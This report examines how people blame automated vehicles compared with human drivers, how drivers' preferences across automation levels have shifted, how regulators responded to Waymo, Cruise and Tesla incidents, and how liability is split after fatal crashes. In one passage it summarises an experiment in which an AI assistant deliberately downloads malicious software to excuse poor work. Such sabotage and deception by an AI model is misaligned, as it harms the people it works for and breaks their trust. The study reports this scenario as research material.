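*Blaming automated vehicles in difficult situations* (Franklin, Awad and Lagnado, 2021) reports two experiments with 198 and 317 people. Each participant read several stories in which either a human or an automated vehicle made the same mistake. Participants blamed the automated vehicle more overall, though the difficulty of the situation affected blame much more than whether a human or a machine was driving. In the second experiment, average blame was about 73 out of 100 for mistakes in simple situations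 and 47 in complex ones. Participants were more likely to expect a mistake from a machine than from a human, so a belief that machines drive better doesn't explain the extra blame. They may think a machine should meet a higher standard before anyone lets it drive.

*The AI Double Standard* (Manoli, Pauketat and Anthis, 2024) describes a similar result from an experiment by Hong, in which 248 people consistently blamed a self-driving car more than a human driver for the same accident and judged more harshly when someone died. Judges may react the same way. In *Judging Autonomous Vehicles*, Rachlinski and Wistrich found a bias against self-driving vehicles among 967 trial judges.

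The two groups of results come partly from different comparisons. Awad and colleagues mostly compared a human and a computer that had both failed in the same car, while the others compared a crash caused by a human with one caused by a computer. *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim* (Nguyen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) notes that the direction of the difference depends on the comparison. This does not fully explain the conflict, because Awad and colleagues found no reliable penalty for the computer even when it alone had made the mistake. The samples came from different countries and the questions differed, either of which could explain the rest.

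On balance, the evidence suggests that people judge a driverless car more harshly than one with a human driver who can share the blame. This gives the substitution view some support, since carmakers could reasonably expect the public to react less strongly to a death if the car had a driver. But the effect is modest, and a driver who reads these results might instead prefer a robotaxi, where someone else gets the blame.

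People may assign some blame even to passengers. In *Not in Control, but Liable*, Zhai, Wang and Liu (2024) found that people hold users of driverless cars and taxis responsible for crashes because they expect users to foresee what could happen. People did not think the users had more control over the driving.

Some of the blame could also fall on the victim. Nguyen and colleagues asked 199 Americans to act as jurors in cases where generative AI had caused harm, such as a fake kidnapping. At first, 36% of them assigned some fault to the AI system itself. The researchers then explained that the system was not a legal person and could not bear fault. In 27% to 73% of the affected answers, depending on the counting method, some of that blame moved to the system's user or the victim. If jurors treat driverless cars similarly, some of the blame they first put on the car might go to someone other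 than the robotaxi company, most obviously a pedestrian who was crossing outside a crosswalk.

### How safe people want a driverless car to be

Shariff, Bonnefon and Rahwan (2021), in *How safe is safe enough*, asked Americans how safe a car would have to be before they would ride in it. Half answered about a self-driving car and half about a human Uber or Lyft driver. Among 1,745 people in the first survey, only 11% would ride in a self-driving car that had 10% fewer accidents than the average driver.

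Most of them also rated their own driving very highly. The median participant thought 66% of accidents would disappear if everyone drove as they did. In a second survey of 896 people, the median participant claimed to be safer than 76% of American drivers. People who rated themselves highly demanded more of the self-driving car, which makes sense if they compare it with themselves. A car slightly safer than the average driver offers no safety benefit to someone who drives much better than average, or believes they do.

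The researchers then tried to correct this belief in an experiment with 1,925 people by telling half of them that most drivers overrate themselves. This lowered that half's rating of their own driving by about 12 percentile points. They also demanded less safety from human drivers, but not from self-driving cars. Across the whole experiment, people wanted a self-driving car to be safer than 79% of drivers and a human driver to be safer than 68%.

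These answers favor driver assistance in one respect. People who think they drive better than three-quarters of the population would see little reason to hand over control, but might accept help with steering as long as they stay in charge. *Community Driving-Safety Deterioration as a Push Factor for Public Endorsement* (Rafe and Das, 2026) cites research by Agarwal and De Freitas in which people preferred lower levels of automation for themselves than for others because they thought well of their own driving. This confidence can explain the preference even without a crash.

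The crash that killed Herzberg may have made the demands stricter. The researchers recruited people for the third experiment on 22 May 2018, about two months after the crash, but there is no matching experiment from before it to compare with. They also argue that companies could make the reaction to a death worse by promising safety. In earlier research they describe, people awarded higher damages for a fire started by a smoke alarm than for one started by a refrigerator, because the alarm was supposed to protect them. Waymo, which promotes its service as safe, would be more exposed to such anger than a carmaker that sells driver assistance as a convenience.

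People's stated safety demands may not reliably predict their behavior. Waymo's reported 82% reduction in injury crashes would satisfy someone who wanted 75% fewer accidents but not someone who wanted 90% fewer. Few passengers, however, are likely to look up the figure before booking. Shariff and colleagues note that nervous passengers can become comfortable, and even too trusting, soon after getting into an automated car.

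### Does one machine's failure count against the others?

The spillover view requires people to hold one system's failure against other systems. *Algorithmic Transference* (Longoni, Cian and Kyung, 2023) reports 13 experiments with 3,724 people on government work such as allocating disability benefits. After an algorithm made a mistake, participants expected a different algorithm to fail more readily than they expected one official to fail after another official's mistake. The researchers attribute this to people seeing algorithms as much alike and humans as individuals.

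Manoli and colleagues found a similar asymmetry in moral judgments. Participants read about a human or AI assistant that deliberately downloaded malicious software to have an excuse for falling behind at work. In the first experiment, with 720 people, the misconduct lowered opinions of similar assistants, whether human or AI. In the second, with 684 people, the researchers gave the assistant a name and asked about AIs or humans in general. The AI's misconduct still lowered opinions of AIs, but the human's did not lower opinions of humans.

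If people judge cars this way, Waymo would suffer when another company's robotaxi killed someone, however different the two companies' software. The experiments are therefore evidence against the view that the damage stays with one company, but the evidence is indirect. Neither set of experiments involved cars, and a chatbot that sabotages its colleagues is quite different from a car that fails to brake. The participants also knew little about the systems beyond what they had just read, whereas regular Waymo passengers have direct experience of its cars.

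It is even less clear that the distrust would extend to driver assistance. People may think of a robotaxi as a machine that drives itself and of Super Cruise as a feature of a car they drive themselves. None of these experiments told people about a fatal robotaxi crash and then asked whether they still wanted driver assistance, which would be the most direct test of whether such a crash moves people toward driver assistance or makes them distrust it too.

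### Which level drivers prefer

Surveys can at least show whether people's opinions of the different levels of automation change together. The AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety has asked Americans about each level every summer since 2019, with between 1,804 and 2,218 respondents a year. Respondents first watched a video explaining the levels. The researchers analysed the answers of licensed drivers who said they understood at least some of it.

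In answer to one question, drivers chose the level of automation they would be most comfortable owning if cost were no barrier. Between 2019 and 2025, the share who chose Level 2 ranged from 20% to 26% and rose over time. Level 3 was about as popular, at 23% to 24%, but neither it nor any other level showed a clear trend. The evidence that more drivers want Level 2 is therefore stronger than the evidence that fewer want a driverless car.

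Drivers' trust that a Level 2 car would help prevent crashes increased, while their trust in Levels 4 and 5 fell. From 2021 to 2025, the share who said they would feel safest with Level 2 grew, and the share who chose Level 4 shrank. Comfort with robotaxis also fell.

Drivers were also less worried about Level 2. In 2025, 47% were very or extremely concerned that a Level 2 system might malfunction, compared with 81% for Level 5. For hacking, the figures were 36% and 68%. Every Level 2 concern the researchers asked about had declined since 2019, while most concerns about higher levels had not changed significantly.

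This is the best survey evidence for the substitution view. If distrust of driverless cars regularly spread to driver assistance, trust in the two should have fallen together. But the video explaining the levels of automation may have helped respondents distinguish the two. The survey shows that drivers can tell the levels apart when someone has just explained them, but most people who read about a crash get no such explanation.

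### The 316 drivers who answered twice

Some drivers took part in 2019 or 2020 and again in 2024 or 2025, so the researchers could see how individuals changed their minds. The table shows numbers of drivers, calculated from the Foundation's percentages.

| Preferred level | 2019 or 2020 | 2024 or 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 33 | 38 | +5 |
| 1 | 30 | 33 | +3 |
| 2 | 76 | 100 | +24 |
| 3 | 70 | 65 | −5 |
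| 4 | 58 | 39 | −19 |
| 5 | 49 | 41 | −8 |

Of the 316 drivers, 111 (35%) moved to a lower level, 74 (23%) moved to a higher one and 131 (41%) stayed at the same level. More than half of those who started at Level 4 or 5 moved down.

Some drivers would move towards the middle even if nobody's real opinion had changed. Drivers who start at Level 5 or Level 0 can only stay there or move towards the middle. If people choose somewhat carelessly between neighbouring levels, some who happened to choose an extreme the first time will choose a more moderate level the second time. This alone could explain why 28 of the 49 drivers at Level 5 moved down and 16 of the 33 at Level 0 moved up.

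But careless answers would also move people from the middle to the extremes, leaving the total for each level roughly the same. Instead, 60 drivers switched to Level 2 and only 36 left it. If each of those 96 drivers had been equally likely to go in either direction, a gap this large would appear only about one time in 50. Level 2 gained a net 20 drivers from Levels 3 to 5 and only 4 from Levels 0 and 1. So the shift towards Level 2 is probably real among these drivers, and it is in the direction the substitution view predicts.

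Among the 316 drivers surveyed twice, the share preferring Level 2 rose from 24% to 32%, a larger change than the gap between the highest and lowest shares in the yearly surveys. Ageing could account for part of the rise. The drivers were about five years older the second time, and in the yearly surveys people aged 60 and over tended to prefer Level 2, while younger drivers favored Levels 4 and 5. The researchers warn that the 316 may not represent the country.

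These figures do not link the change to a crash. The first survey took place more than a year after Herzberg's death, so it cannot show what drivers preferred before she died. The Foundation's researchers think news coverage of robotaxis probably contributed to the doubts about higher levels, but they did not test this. Their examples are of robotaxis passing stopped school buses, driving through police scenes and making illegal U-turns, not of fatal crashes.

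Familiarity explains the growing trust in Level 2 at least as well as robotaxi crashes do. Most newer cars can now combine lane centring with adaptive cruise control, so many drivers have been able to try partial automation. In a field experiment by Liu's team, 300 people rode as passengers in a partly automated car and trusted the technology significantly more afterwards. If experience raises trust, driver assistance would have become more popular even without robotaxi crashes.

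### Safety features and brands

In AAA's January 2025 survey, 78% of drivers called better safety systems a top priority, and only 13% said the same of self-driving cars. This supports the idea that people would rather have help with driving than be replaced as drivers, but it provides little evidence about Level 2 specifically, as distinct from simpler safety features.

S&P Global Mobility's *Consumers desire automated safety over self-driving tech* separates the two more clearly. In spring 2023, the company asked 7,732 people around the world which features they wanted in a car.

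| Feature | Share who wanted it |
|---|---|
| Blind-spot warning | 83% |
| Level 2 | 69% |
| Hands-off driving on highways, still under supervision | 65% |
| Self-driving | 61% |

Desire falls as automation rises, with the biggest drop, 14 points, between a warning and Level 2, and a drop of only 8 points between Level 2 and self-driving. The overall decline seems to fit the substitution view, but many buyers seem to draw the line where the car starts to steer itself. They might well react to a robotaxi death by wanting less of any such system. Spillover is also more likely because buyers are confused about what the systems do, as S&P Global Mobility's analysts found. Some asked whether a car was self-driving or would just help them a bit.

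Respondents in mainland China were the most enthusiastic about self-driving, and those in the United States, Britain and Germany were the least. A worldwide average may therefore understate the gap between Level 2 and self-driving in the countries where drivers are most cautious.

A 2018 poll provides some evidence on whether a death damages a particular brand. In March and April, after the Uber crash in Tempe and the Tesla crash in Mountain View, the car-shopping site Autolist asked 1,326 consumers which company they most trusted to bring a self-driving car to market. Morris reports in *The Most Trusted Company For Self-Driving Tech* that 32% chose Tesla, 15% Toyota, 6% Uber and fewer than 1% Waymo, while 27% trusted none.

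Tesla's lead suggests that a death involving driver assistance need not ruin the company's reputation, which is some evidence against the spillover view. Uber's low score fits the idea that the damage falls on the company responsible, but without a poll from before the crash, nobody can tell whether Uber had scored higher then. Familiarity probably explains much of the result, since Tesla was the best-known name in the field and the poll did not mention that Waymo belonged to Google's parent company. Because people had to pick the company they trusted most, Tesla could also have kept first place even if trust in every company had fallen.

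## What regulators do after a crash and which systems they restrict

Regulators can restrict a company's cars regardless of public opinion. In November 2026 California barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways after a series of incidents that injured nobody. NHTSA has linked Tesla's Autopilot to at least 13 fatal crashes but has never taken the system off the road. Much of this difference arises because the agencies have stronger legal powers over a robotaxi fleet than over cars that customers own.

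### From a request for information to a new rule

NHTSA's mildest option is to demand information by a set date. In December 2025 it gave Waymo until 20 January to explain how it was fixing its cars' behavior near schools, according to CBT News' *waymo issues software recall after 19 illegal school bus passings in texas*. Since 2021 a standing order has also required companies to report serious crashes involving driver assistance or driverless cars. The agency can fine a company for leaving information out of a report, but the fines are modest. Cruise paid $1.5 million in 2024 because its crash reports did not mention that its car had dragged a woman.

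An investigation is more serious, but the cars stay on the road during it. NHTSA usually starts with a preliminary evaluation of whether a defect may exist, and may then move to a longer engineering analysis.

In a recall, the company has to fix a safety defect at its own expense. With modern cars the fix is often a software update, so the owner may never have to take the car to a garage. The company usually decides on the recall itself, sometimes under pressure from NHTSA. When Waymo recalled its cars over freeway construction zones in June 2026, NHTSA acknowledged the notice and asked Waymo to check the details (*Software May Allow Vehicle to Enter and Drive In Freeway Construction Zones*, 2026). If a company refuses to recall a car, NHTSA can order it to, but the agency must first formally find that a defect exists, and the company can fight that finding in court.

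State permit agencies can act faster and more harshly, by limiting where, when or how many driverless cars a company may run, or by suspending its permit. A new rule takes longer than either step, but it applies to every company, including those that have done nothing wrong.

### Why a robotaxi fleet is easier to stop

A company needs a permit to run driverless cars in California, and the DMV can suspend that permit immediately, as it did with Cruise. The company can comply within hours because it owns the cars and controls their software. Waymo owned all 3,871 cars covered by the June recall, so it had no other owners or dealers to notify.

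Driver assistance needs no such permit in the United States. Carmakers certify for themselves that a new model meets federal safety standards, and none of those standards covers how well a Level 2 system steers. After the sale, the cars belong to customers in every state. To restrict a system, NHTSA generally has to show that the system has a defect that creates an unreasonable risk.

KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’* reports that California's freeway restriction will stay in place until Waymo "demonstrates" to the DMV that it has taken effective corrective action. With driver assistance, the burden of proof falls on the regulator instead, and a carmaker can keep selling its system until NHTSA proves a defect. Regulators have more direct control in China and Europe, where such systems need approval before sale.

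American states have some power over driver assistance. In 2022 the California DMV accused Tesla of misleading buyers with the names Autopilot and Full Self-Driving, and in December 2025 it threatened a 30-day suspension of the company's licence to sell cars in the state. Tesla avoided it by changing its marketing. But the case took more than three years, and because it dealt only with advertising, customers could keep using the software throughout.

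### Waymo and the school buses

American drivers generally have to stop for a school bus with flashing red lights and its stop arm out. In 2025, some of Waymo's cars slowed or stopped for such buses and then drove on. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports that the school district in Austin, Texas, documented 19 violations, including one while a student was crossing the street, and that Atlanta schools recorded six more. NHTSA opened a preliminary evaluation in October 2025.

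Waymo installed a fix across the fleet between 5 and 17 November. Its safety board then considered, among other things, how often human drivers illegally pass school buses, and decided on 2 December to recall the cars, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). The company knew of 12 citations and no collisions.

The fix did not work well enough. Austin's schools reported that violations continued after the updates, including one on 1 December, according to CBT News. The NTSB is investigating another violation, on 12 January 2026, along with similar incidents in the district. On 9 November 2026, NHTSA opened a recall query covering 2,895 Waymos to assess whether the recall had solved the problem. Claims Journal reports that most of the incidents under review happened after Waymo said it had finished the update.

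Waymo's cars kept making a dangerous mistake around children after the company said it had fixed the problem, but no regulator is known to have limited the service as a result.

### A flooded road and a child in Santa Monica

On 20 April 2026 an empty Waymo in San Antonio, Texas, detected a flooded road ahead, slowed down and drove into the water. The flood washed it into Salado Creek, according to Navarro and Clayton (2026), in *Waymo recalls almost 3,800 robotaxis after flooding incident in San Antonio*. The same mistake could have killed a passenger. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) describes the defect as a tendency, on faster roads, to slow but not stop for a lane that may be too flooded to cross. All the affected cars had an interim fix by the time Waymo filed the report on 6 May.

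A Waymo car injured a nine-year-old girl in Santa Monica on 23 January 2026, but it is less clear that the car did anything wrong. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026) gives a preliminary account. The girl got out of a car in a queue outside her school and hurried into the road between that car and the SUV in front. The Waymo was travelling at 17 mph in a 25 mph zone, about 40 feet past the end of a 15 mph zone. It braked before hitting her, and a Waymo employee in Michigan then called the emergency services.

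The NTSB and NHTSA could eventually press Waymo to drive more slowly near schools, but neither inquiry restricted the cars in the meantime.

The June recall was Waymo's sixth, according to Roads & Bridges' *Why Did Waymo Pull Its Robotaxis Off Highways?*. Earlier ones addressed low-speed collisions with gates, chains and utility poles, and how the cars reacted to towed vehicles. Two more in November bring the total to at least eight. The number of recalls is a poor measure of danger, because a company that reports its software faults promptly will have more recalls than one that waits for NHTSA to find them.

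### The freeway pause of May 2026

Waymo began taking passengers on Californian freeways in November 2025. Its cars first had trouble with roadworks in Phoenix in April 2026, when they drove past signs closing freeway ramps and into planned construction zones, once on 11 April and five times on 19 April. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had changed how its cars handled closures.

On 18 May, seven Waymos in the San Francisco Bay Area again drove between the cones marking a closed lane and into active roadworks. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), which Waymo filled in, explains that the software had given too much weight to avoiding other hazards, had failed to recognise the construction zone, or both. *Waymos Set to Return to SF Freeways Following Mishaps, Recall* (Barmann, 2026) cites a passenger's post saying that the car had "blasted through cones" and sped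 away from the police.

Waymo stopped freeway rides the next day and decided on 8 June to issue the recall. It updated the software and began returning to freeways in late July.

In August, California's utilities commission, which also has to approve paid robotaxi services, let Waymo expand across the Bay Area and Los Angeles and enter Sacramento and San Diego. Sinkewicz (2026), in *Waymo gets regulatory approval to scale up robotaxi service across California*, reported the approval eight days after a pedestrian died in the Dallas crash. The commission evidently still trusted Waymo enough to let it grow after a death in another state for which police blamed nobody.

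### California's order of 11 November 2026

The software update did not solve the problem. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports that Waymo counted eight incidents involving closed lanes between 1 October and 6 November and three more on 9 November.

Two of the incidents after the update drew most of the attention. On 5 November three Waymos entered a construction closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame. The next day another tried to get past highway patrol officers on Interstate 280 in San Francisco who were running a traffic break, in which a patrol car weaves slowly across the lanes to hold traffic back. Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* describes widely shared footage of an officer swerving in front of the Waymo to slow it down.

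The DMV changed Waymo's permit on 11 November to ban driverless freeway driving. DMV spokesman Jonathan Groveman called that driving "an imminent hazard to public safety" because the cars kept entering zones where people were working. He told KQED that this had continued after the restrictions and fixes that followed the May incidents. Paoletto (2026) reports in *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* that the public heard about the order only on 17 November.

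Waymo replied that the Route 101 incident had caused no injuries or collisions, and Potter quotes the company as calling the episodes "largely isolated incidents". Its ride count partly supports that description. At half a million rides a week, Waymo provided nearly 3 million rides between 1 October and 9 November, or about 260,000 for each closed-lane incident. But many of those rides never used a freeway, so the rate per freeway trip was higher. A car that enters roadworks at speed can also kill several people on foot, and the DMV had already seen one fix fail.

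Waymo's pause was nationwide, while the order applied only in California. The company kept testing on freeways with safety drivers and carrying passengers on ordinary streets, according to *What California regulators want from Waymo* (Nusca, 2026).

On 20 November Waymo issued two recalls, each covering 4,488 cars, apparently its entire fleet. One was for the closed lanes, and the other was for intersections where a police officer directs traffic by hand, because the cars did not always stay stopped when told to. In *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis*, Hogan traces both faults to the software, which often fails to interpret the wave or swerve that people in charge of a road use to override its normal rules. Human drivers usually understand these signals.

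Waymo had fixed the fault with hand signals before it filed the recall. It had no final remedy for the closed lanes by 30 November, and its interim remedy was to keep the cars off freeways. The DMV has not said when it might lift the ban.

### State rules in California and Texas

The November order was the kind of limit that California had written into its rules a few months earlier. California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026) announced the new rules on 28 April. They let the department restrict a company's fleet size and where, how fast and in what weather its cars may drive. The department can now order a company to halve its fleet, which it had to persuade Cruise to do in August 2023.

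This probably makes the DMV more willing to act. An agency that can only suspend a whole fleet may hesitate until someone is badly hurt, particularly if many people rely on the service. Barring a fleet from one type of road is easier to justify, which helps explain why Waymo lost access to freeways even though it had not injured anyone on them.

The rules also require companies to answer emergency crews within 30 seconds. Local officials can close an area to driverless cars electronically, and companies must direct their cars to leave within two minutes. When a driverless car breaks a traffic law, there is no driver to ticket, so police can issue a notice to the company.

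To get a permit for commercial service, a company must first test its vehicles with safety drivers and then without them. Ordinary cars must cover at least 50,000 miles in each phase. The company must also submit a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that the vehicles and the operation are safe. The same rules tightened California's supervision of the industry and allowed driverless heavy trucks in the state for the first time.

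Texas has asked for much less. A 2017 law stopped cities from making their own rules for driverless cars, and for years the state required little more than registration, insurance, a recording device and a car able to obey traffic law. A 2025 law requires commercial driverless services to get state authorization. Companies get it largely by certifying that their cars meet the requirements, and unlike California, Texas sets no minimum test mileage. The state can restrict, suspend or revoke the authorization if the cars endanger the public.

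That requirement took effect only in 2026. When Austin's schools reported the first violations in autumn 2025, Texas had no such authorization to take away, and the city could not make its own rules. The response to the school bus incidents therefore came mostly from federal agencies, whose tools work more slowly. If Waymo's cars had illegally passed school buses in San Francisco, the DMV might well have limited where or when they could drive.

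### Congress and national rules

Federal law could change this balance. The Senate bill that stalled after the Tempe crash would have limited what states could require of driverless cars. Its failure left California's permit system intact. If the bill had passed, the DMV might have had less power over Cruise in 2023 and Waymo in 2026.

The SELF DRIVE Act, a House bill introduced in 2026, revives the idea. It would require companies to prepare a safety case, and would let each carmaker sell as many as 90,000 cars a year without standard equipment such as a steering wheel, up from 2,500 now. It would also limit states' power to set their own requirements. The bill will lapse if Congress does not pass it by early January 2027, when the current term ends.

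The provision on state powers matters most. If Congress left driverless cars mainly to NHTSA, regulators would treat them more like driver assistance and would have to prove a defect before restricting them. A robotaxi company that caused a death could then keep operating longer, and driver assistance would lose much of its regulatory advantage. But depending on its wording, a national law might still let states control permits.

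Federal regulators have not become consistently stricter as crashes have accumulated. In 2025 the Department of Transportation eased the crash-reporting order, so companies no longer have to report a driver-assistance crash just because a vehicle needed towing. The change reduced paperwork but left NHTSA with less evidence for the defect cases it relies on.

### NHTSA's investigations of Autopilot and Full Self-Driving

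NHTSA opened its main Autopilot investigation in August 2021, after 11 crashes in which Teslas hit vehicles at emergency scenes or drove into the scenes. It moved to an engineering analysis in June 2022. Tesla disagreed with the agency's analysis, but in December 2023 it recalled just over 2 million cars, nearly every Tesla on American roads, and sent them an update with more warnings for inattentive drivers. The recall came 28 months after the investigation began, whereas California restricted Waymo six days after Waymo's cars drove into the roadworks near Burlingame.

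When NHTSA closed the investigation in April 2024, it reported at least 13 fatal crashes in which drivers' foreseeable misuse of Autopilot had apparently played a part. It concluded that the system did too little to keep drivers attentive, given how much it let them do. It also opened a recall query because Teslas kept crashing after the update. Part of the update was optional, and drivers could easily turn that part off again.

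The agency has followed a similar course with Full Self-Driving. Tesla issued a recall in February 2023 because the software tended to break traffic laws, for example by going straight from a turn-only lane. In October 2024 NHTSA opened an investigation into about 2.4 million cars after four crashes in sun glare, fog or dust, one of which killed a pedestrian. A year later it opened another investigation, covering almost 2.9 million cars, after reports that the software had run red lights and driven into oncoming lanes. Drivers could still use the system when each investigation opened.

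Regulators have treated other carmakers the same way. NHTSA began investigating Ford's BlueCruise in April 2024 after two fatal crashes and moved to an engineering analysis in January 2025, but it did not stop drivers from using the system.

Some of this leniency is reasonable. Autopilot was in hundreds of times as many cars as Waymo has, so a count of deaths is weak evidence of which system is more dangerous. The driver of a Level 2 car can also brake when the software heads for a row of cones, while a passenger in the back of a Waymo cannot. But NHTSA found that drivers often weren't paying attention when they were needed, which weakens the second argument.

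Defect law also applies more widely than a state permit. The Autopilot recall changed the software in 2 million cars across the country, while California's order took a few thousand cars off some of the state's roads. Regulators restrict driver assistance slowly, usually by adding warnings and driver monitoring.

### Does death, concealment or repetition bring the harshest response?

The table compares nine American cases. "Repetition" means that the same failure had already happened before the official response.

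| Case | Death? | Concealment? | Repetition? | Strongest official response | What a regulator restricted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uber test car, 2018 | Yes | None found | No | Suspension in Arizona | Uber's test cars |
| Cruise, October 2023 | No, serious injury | Yes, dragging left out | No, but other incidents | Suspension in California | Cruise's driverless cars |
| Waymo, school buses, 2025–26 | No | None known | Yes, also after a fix | Recall, then recall query | Nothing |
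| Waymo, Santa Monica, January 2026 | No, minor injuries | None known | No | Federal investigations | Nothing |
| Waymo, flooded road, April 2026 | No | None known | No | Recall | Nothing |
| Waymo, freeways, April–May 2026 | No | None known | Yes | Recall | Nothing known; Waymo paused the rides |
| Waymo, Dallas, August 2026 | Yes, nobody at fault | None known | No | None known | Nothing |
| Waymo, freeways, October–November 2026 | No | None known | Yes, also after a fix | Permit limit in California | Driverless freeway driving |
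| Tesla Autopilot, 2021–24 | Yes, at least 13 fatal crashes | None found | Yes, also after a fix | Recall, then recall query | Nothing |

Regulators restricted the cars in one of the three cases with a death and two of the six without one, so on a simple count, a death predicts very little about whether they will impose restrictions. But the three deaths were very different. Nobody was at fault in Dallas, and no permit agency had authority over Autopilot. The Uber crash is the only one in the table in which a car meant to drive itself caused a death. Arizona, one of the states friendliest to the industry, suspended the company eight days later. California would probably react at least as strongly if a driverless robotaxi killed someone and was at fault.

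Repeated failure is no better a predictor of restrictions. Regulators imposed a restriction in only one of the four cases where the same failure had happened before. In the school bus and Autopilot cases, they did not impose one even though the failure recurred after an attempted fix.

The DMV suspended Cruise in the only case where a regulator alleged that a company had concealed information. One case can't establish a pattern, and the DMV also objected to how Cruise's car had behaved. In August 2025 NHTSA opened an audit of Tesla because the company had submitted many crash reports months late, which Tesla blamed on a problem with its data collection. An audit is milder than a suspension, but late reports are less serious than a misleading briefing, and NHTSA had no permit to withdraw.

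Comparing only the California DMV's decisions is fairer, because the agency had similar powers over Cruise and Waymo. It imposed no known restriction after Waymo's single collision with a child, which caused minor injuries. It barred Waymo from one type of road when the company's cars kept entering construction zones after a fix. It withdrew all of Cruise's driverless permits after a serious injury that the company had not fully described. The halving of Cruise's fleet two months earlier fits the same pattern, since it followed repeated incidents but no dispute about honesty.

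These cases suggest that a company loses part of its service after repeated incidents and can lose all of it for concealment. But the cases come from one agency and two companies, and the rules changed between them. Under the new rules, the DMV might have limited Cruise's service instead of suspending it. Nine cases are also far too few to estimate the separate effects of death, concealment and repeated incidents, and these nine became well known partly because regulators acted on them.

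The strongest pattern in the table is that all three restrictions fell on cars meant to drive themselves. Each applied to one company, in a state that had the power to stop its cars. Since 11 November, a Californian can travel on Route 101 hands-free with Super Cruise but cannot make the same trip in a driverless Waymo. This gives driver assistance an advantage even if nobody loses trust in robotaxis. The effect on sales is probably small, because a Waymo passenger whose trip now takes longer can more easily call an Uber than buy a car with Super Cruise.

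## Who is liable when the car was driving and when a human was

Courts decide who pays damages for a death, and a large enough award can change a carmaker's plans, as a suspended permit can. If a human was supposed to be watching the road, the carmaker can argue that the human should pay most of the damages, but a robotaxi company has no driver to share the blame.

### Negligence, product liability and shared fault

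After a fatal crash, the victim's family can sue the driver for negligence. They must show that the driver took less care than a reasonable person would have, and that this helped cause the death. This is usually easy to prove if the driver was looking at a phone.

The claim against a carmaker is usually for product liability, a maker's duty to pay for harm from a defective product or inadequate warnings. The family must prove a defect, normally with expert witnesses, but may not have to prove that the maker was careless. The *Omnibus Order on Motion for Summary Judgment and Daubert Motions* (2025), a ruling by the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida in a lawsuit over Tesla's Autopilot, describes two tests for a defective design. Under the consumer-expectation test, a design is defective if the product is less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect when used as intended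 or misused in a way the maker could have foreseen. Under the risk-utility test, it is defective if a reasonable alternative design would have reduced a foreseeable danger and the product is not reasonably safe without it. A maker has no duty to warn of an obvious danger.

Foreseeable misuse matters a great deal to liability for driver assistance. Federal investigators have repeatedly found that drivers stop paying attention when a system steers well, so a carmaker can't easily claim it never expected this. But the law doesn't make carmakers pay for every accident that a more cautious design would have prevented.

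A jury can find both a driver and a carmaker at fault and assign each a percentage of the blame. In Florida each generally pays only its own share, while in some other states the victim's family can collect the whole sum from whichever defendant has money. A victim's carelessness reduces the award, and in most states a victim who was mostly to blame gets nothing.

### One death under three arrangements

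Suppose a car hits and kills a woman in a crosswalk at night, in a state with Florida's rule on shares. The software detected her but did not brake. Her family's losses total $10 million, and she did nothing wrong.

| Who was driving | Whom the family sues | What the family must prove | Who owes the $10 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| A human with driver assistance | The driver, and often the carmaker | The driver was careless; a defect helped cause the death | With a 67/33 split of fault, the driver owes $6.7 million and the carmaker $3.3 million |
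| A Level 3 system that had not asked the human to take over | The carmaker | The system was defective | Mainly the carmaker |
| A Level 3 system that had asked, without a response | The driver and the carmaker | The driver ignored a fair warning; a defect helped cause the death | Both, depending on how much warning the car gave |
| A driverless car | The robotaxi company, and perhaps its suppliers | The company was careless or the car was defective | The company and any supplier at fault |

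With driver assistance, the driver's carelessness is easy to prove, but a driver with $100,000 of insurance and no savings cannot pay $6.7 million. The family therefore has a strong reason to sue the carmaker too, and might argue that better driver monitoring would have prevented the crash. If they succeed, they collect $3.4 million of their $10 million in damages. Because a human was supervising, the carmaker avoids paying two-thirds of the damages, and the family bears almost all of that loss.

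At Level 3, liability depends on what happened in the last few seconds before the crash. If the car alerted the driver to take over ten seconds before impact and the driver kept watching a film, a jury would probably put much of the fault on the driver. If the alert came only two seconds before, both sides would have an argument. The car's data should show when the alert came, but the carmaker usually holds it.

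In the driverless case, the family has a defendant that can pay, but it may find it harder to prove its case. A family suing a human driver can show that the driver wasn't looking, whereas a defect claim may require experts to examine the software and identify a better design. Phil Koopman and the law professor William Widen have proposed treating the computer as a driver with the same duty of care as a human. The family would then only have to show that a careful human would have avoided hitting the woman.

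Many such cases would never reach a jury. A robotaxi company has good reason to settle quickly, since a trial could expose its software and internal messages. Uber settled with Elaine Herzberg's husband and daughter within two weeks of her death.

### The crash in Key Largo

The leading American case on shared fault is *Benavides v. Tesla*, which arose from a crash in Key Largo, Florida, on 25 April 2019. George McGee was driving home from work in a Tesla Model S with Autopilot on. Autopilot would have held the car to 45 mph, but he pressed the accelerator and took it to 62. He then dropped his phone and reached down for it. The car ran a stop sign at a T-junction and hit a parked Chevrolet Tahoe, which struck two people standing beside it. Naibel Benavides Leon, 22, died, and her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo, was seriously injured.

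Much of the evidence in the court's order suggested that McGee was at fault. He told the emergency operator that he hadn't been looking. He agreed that he would have had a clear view of the junction from at least 1,000 feet away, or 11 seconds at the speed the car was going. He knew that it was up to him, rather than the car, to stop at signs.

But the car had detected the stop sign, the edge of the road, a pedestrian and the Tahoe, and neither sounded an alarm nor braked. Tesla's manual said the steering feature was only for highways and limited-access roads, yet the software let McGee use it on a two-lane country road. In the three months he had owned the car, he had also had 23 "strikeouts", in which the car switched Autopilot off because he wasn't paying attention. He could turn it back on by shifting into park and then back into drive.

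The victims' lawyers built their case on these gaps. Marquette Law School's *Tesla to Face Jury Trial over Autopilot Defects* identifies two main theories of defect: that drivers could use Autopilot on roads it could not handle, and that the car did too little to keep them attentive. GM's Super Cruise helped support the claim about roads because it already worked only on roads GM had approved. The NTSB had recommended in 2017 that carmakers add such limits.

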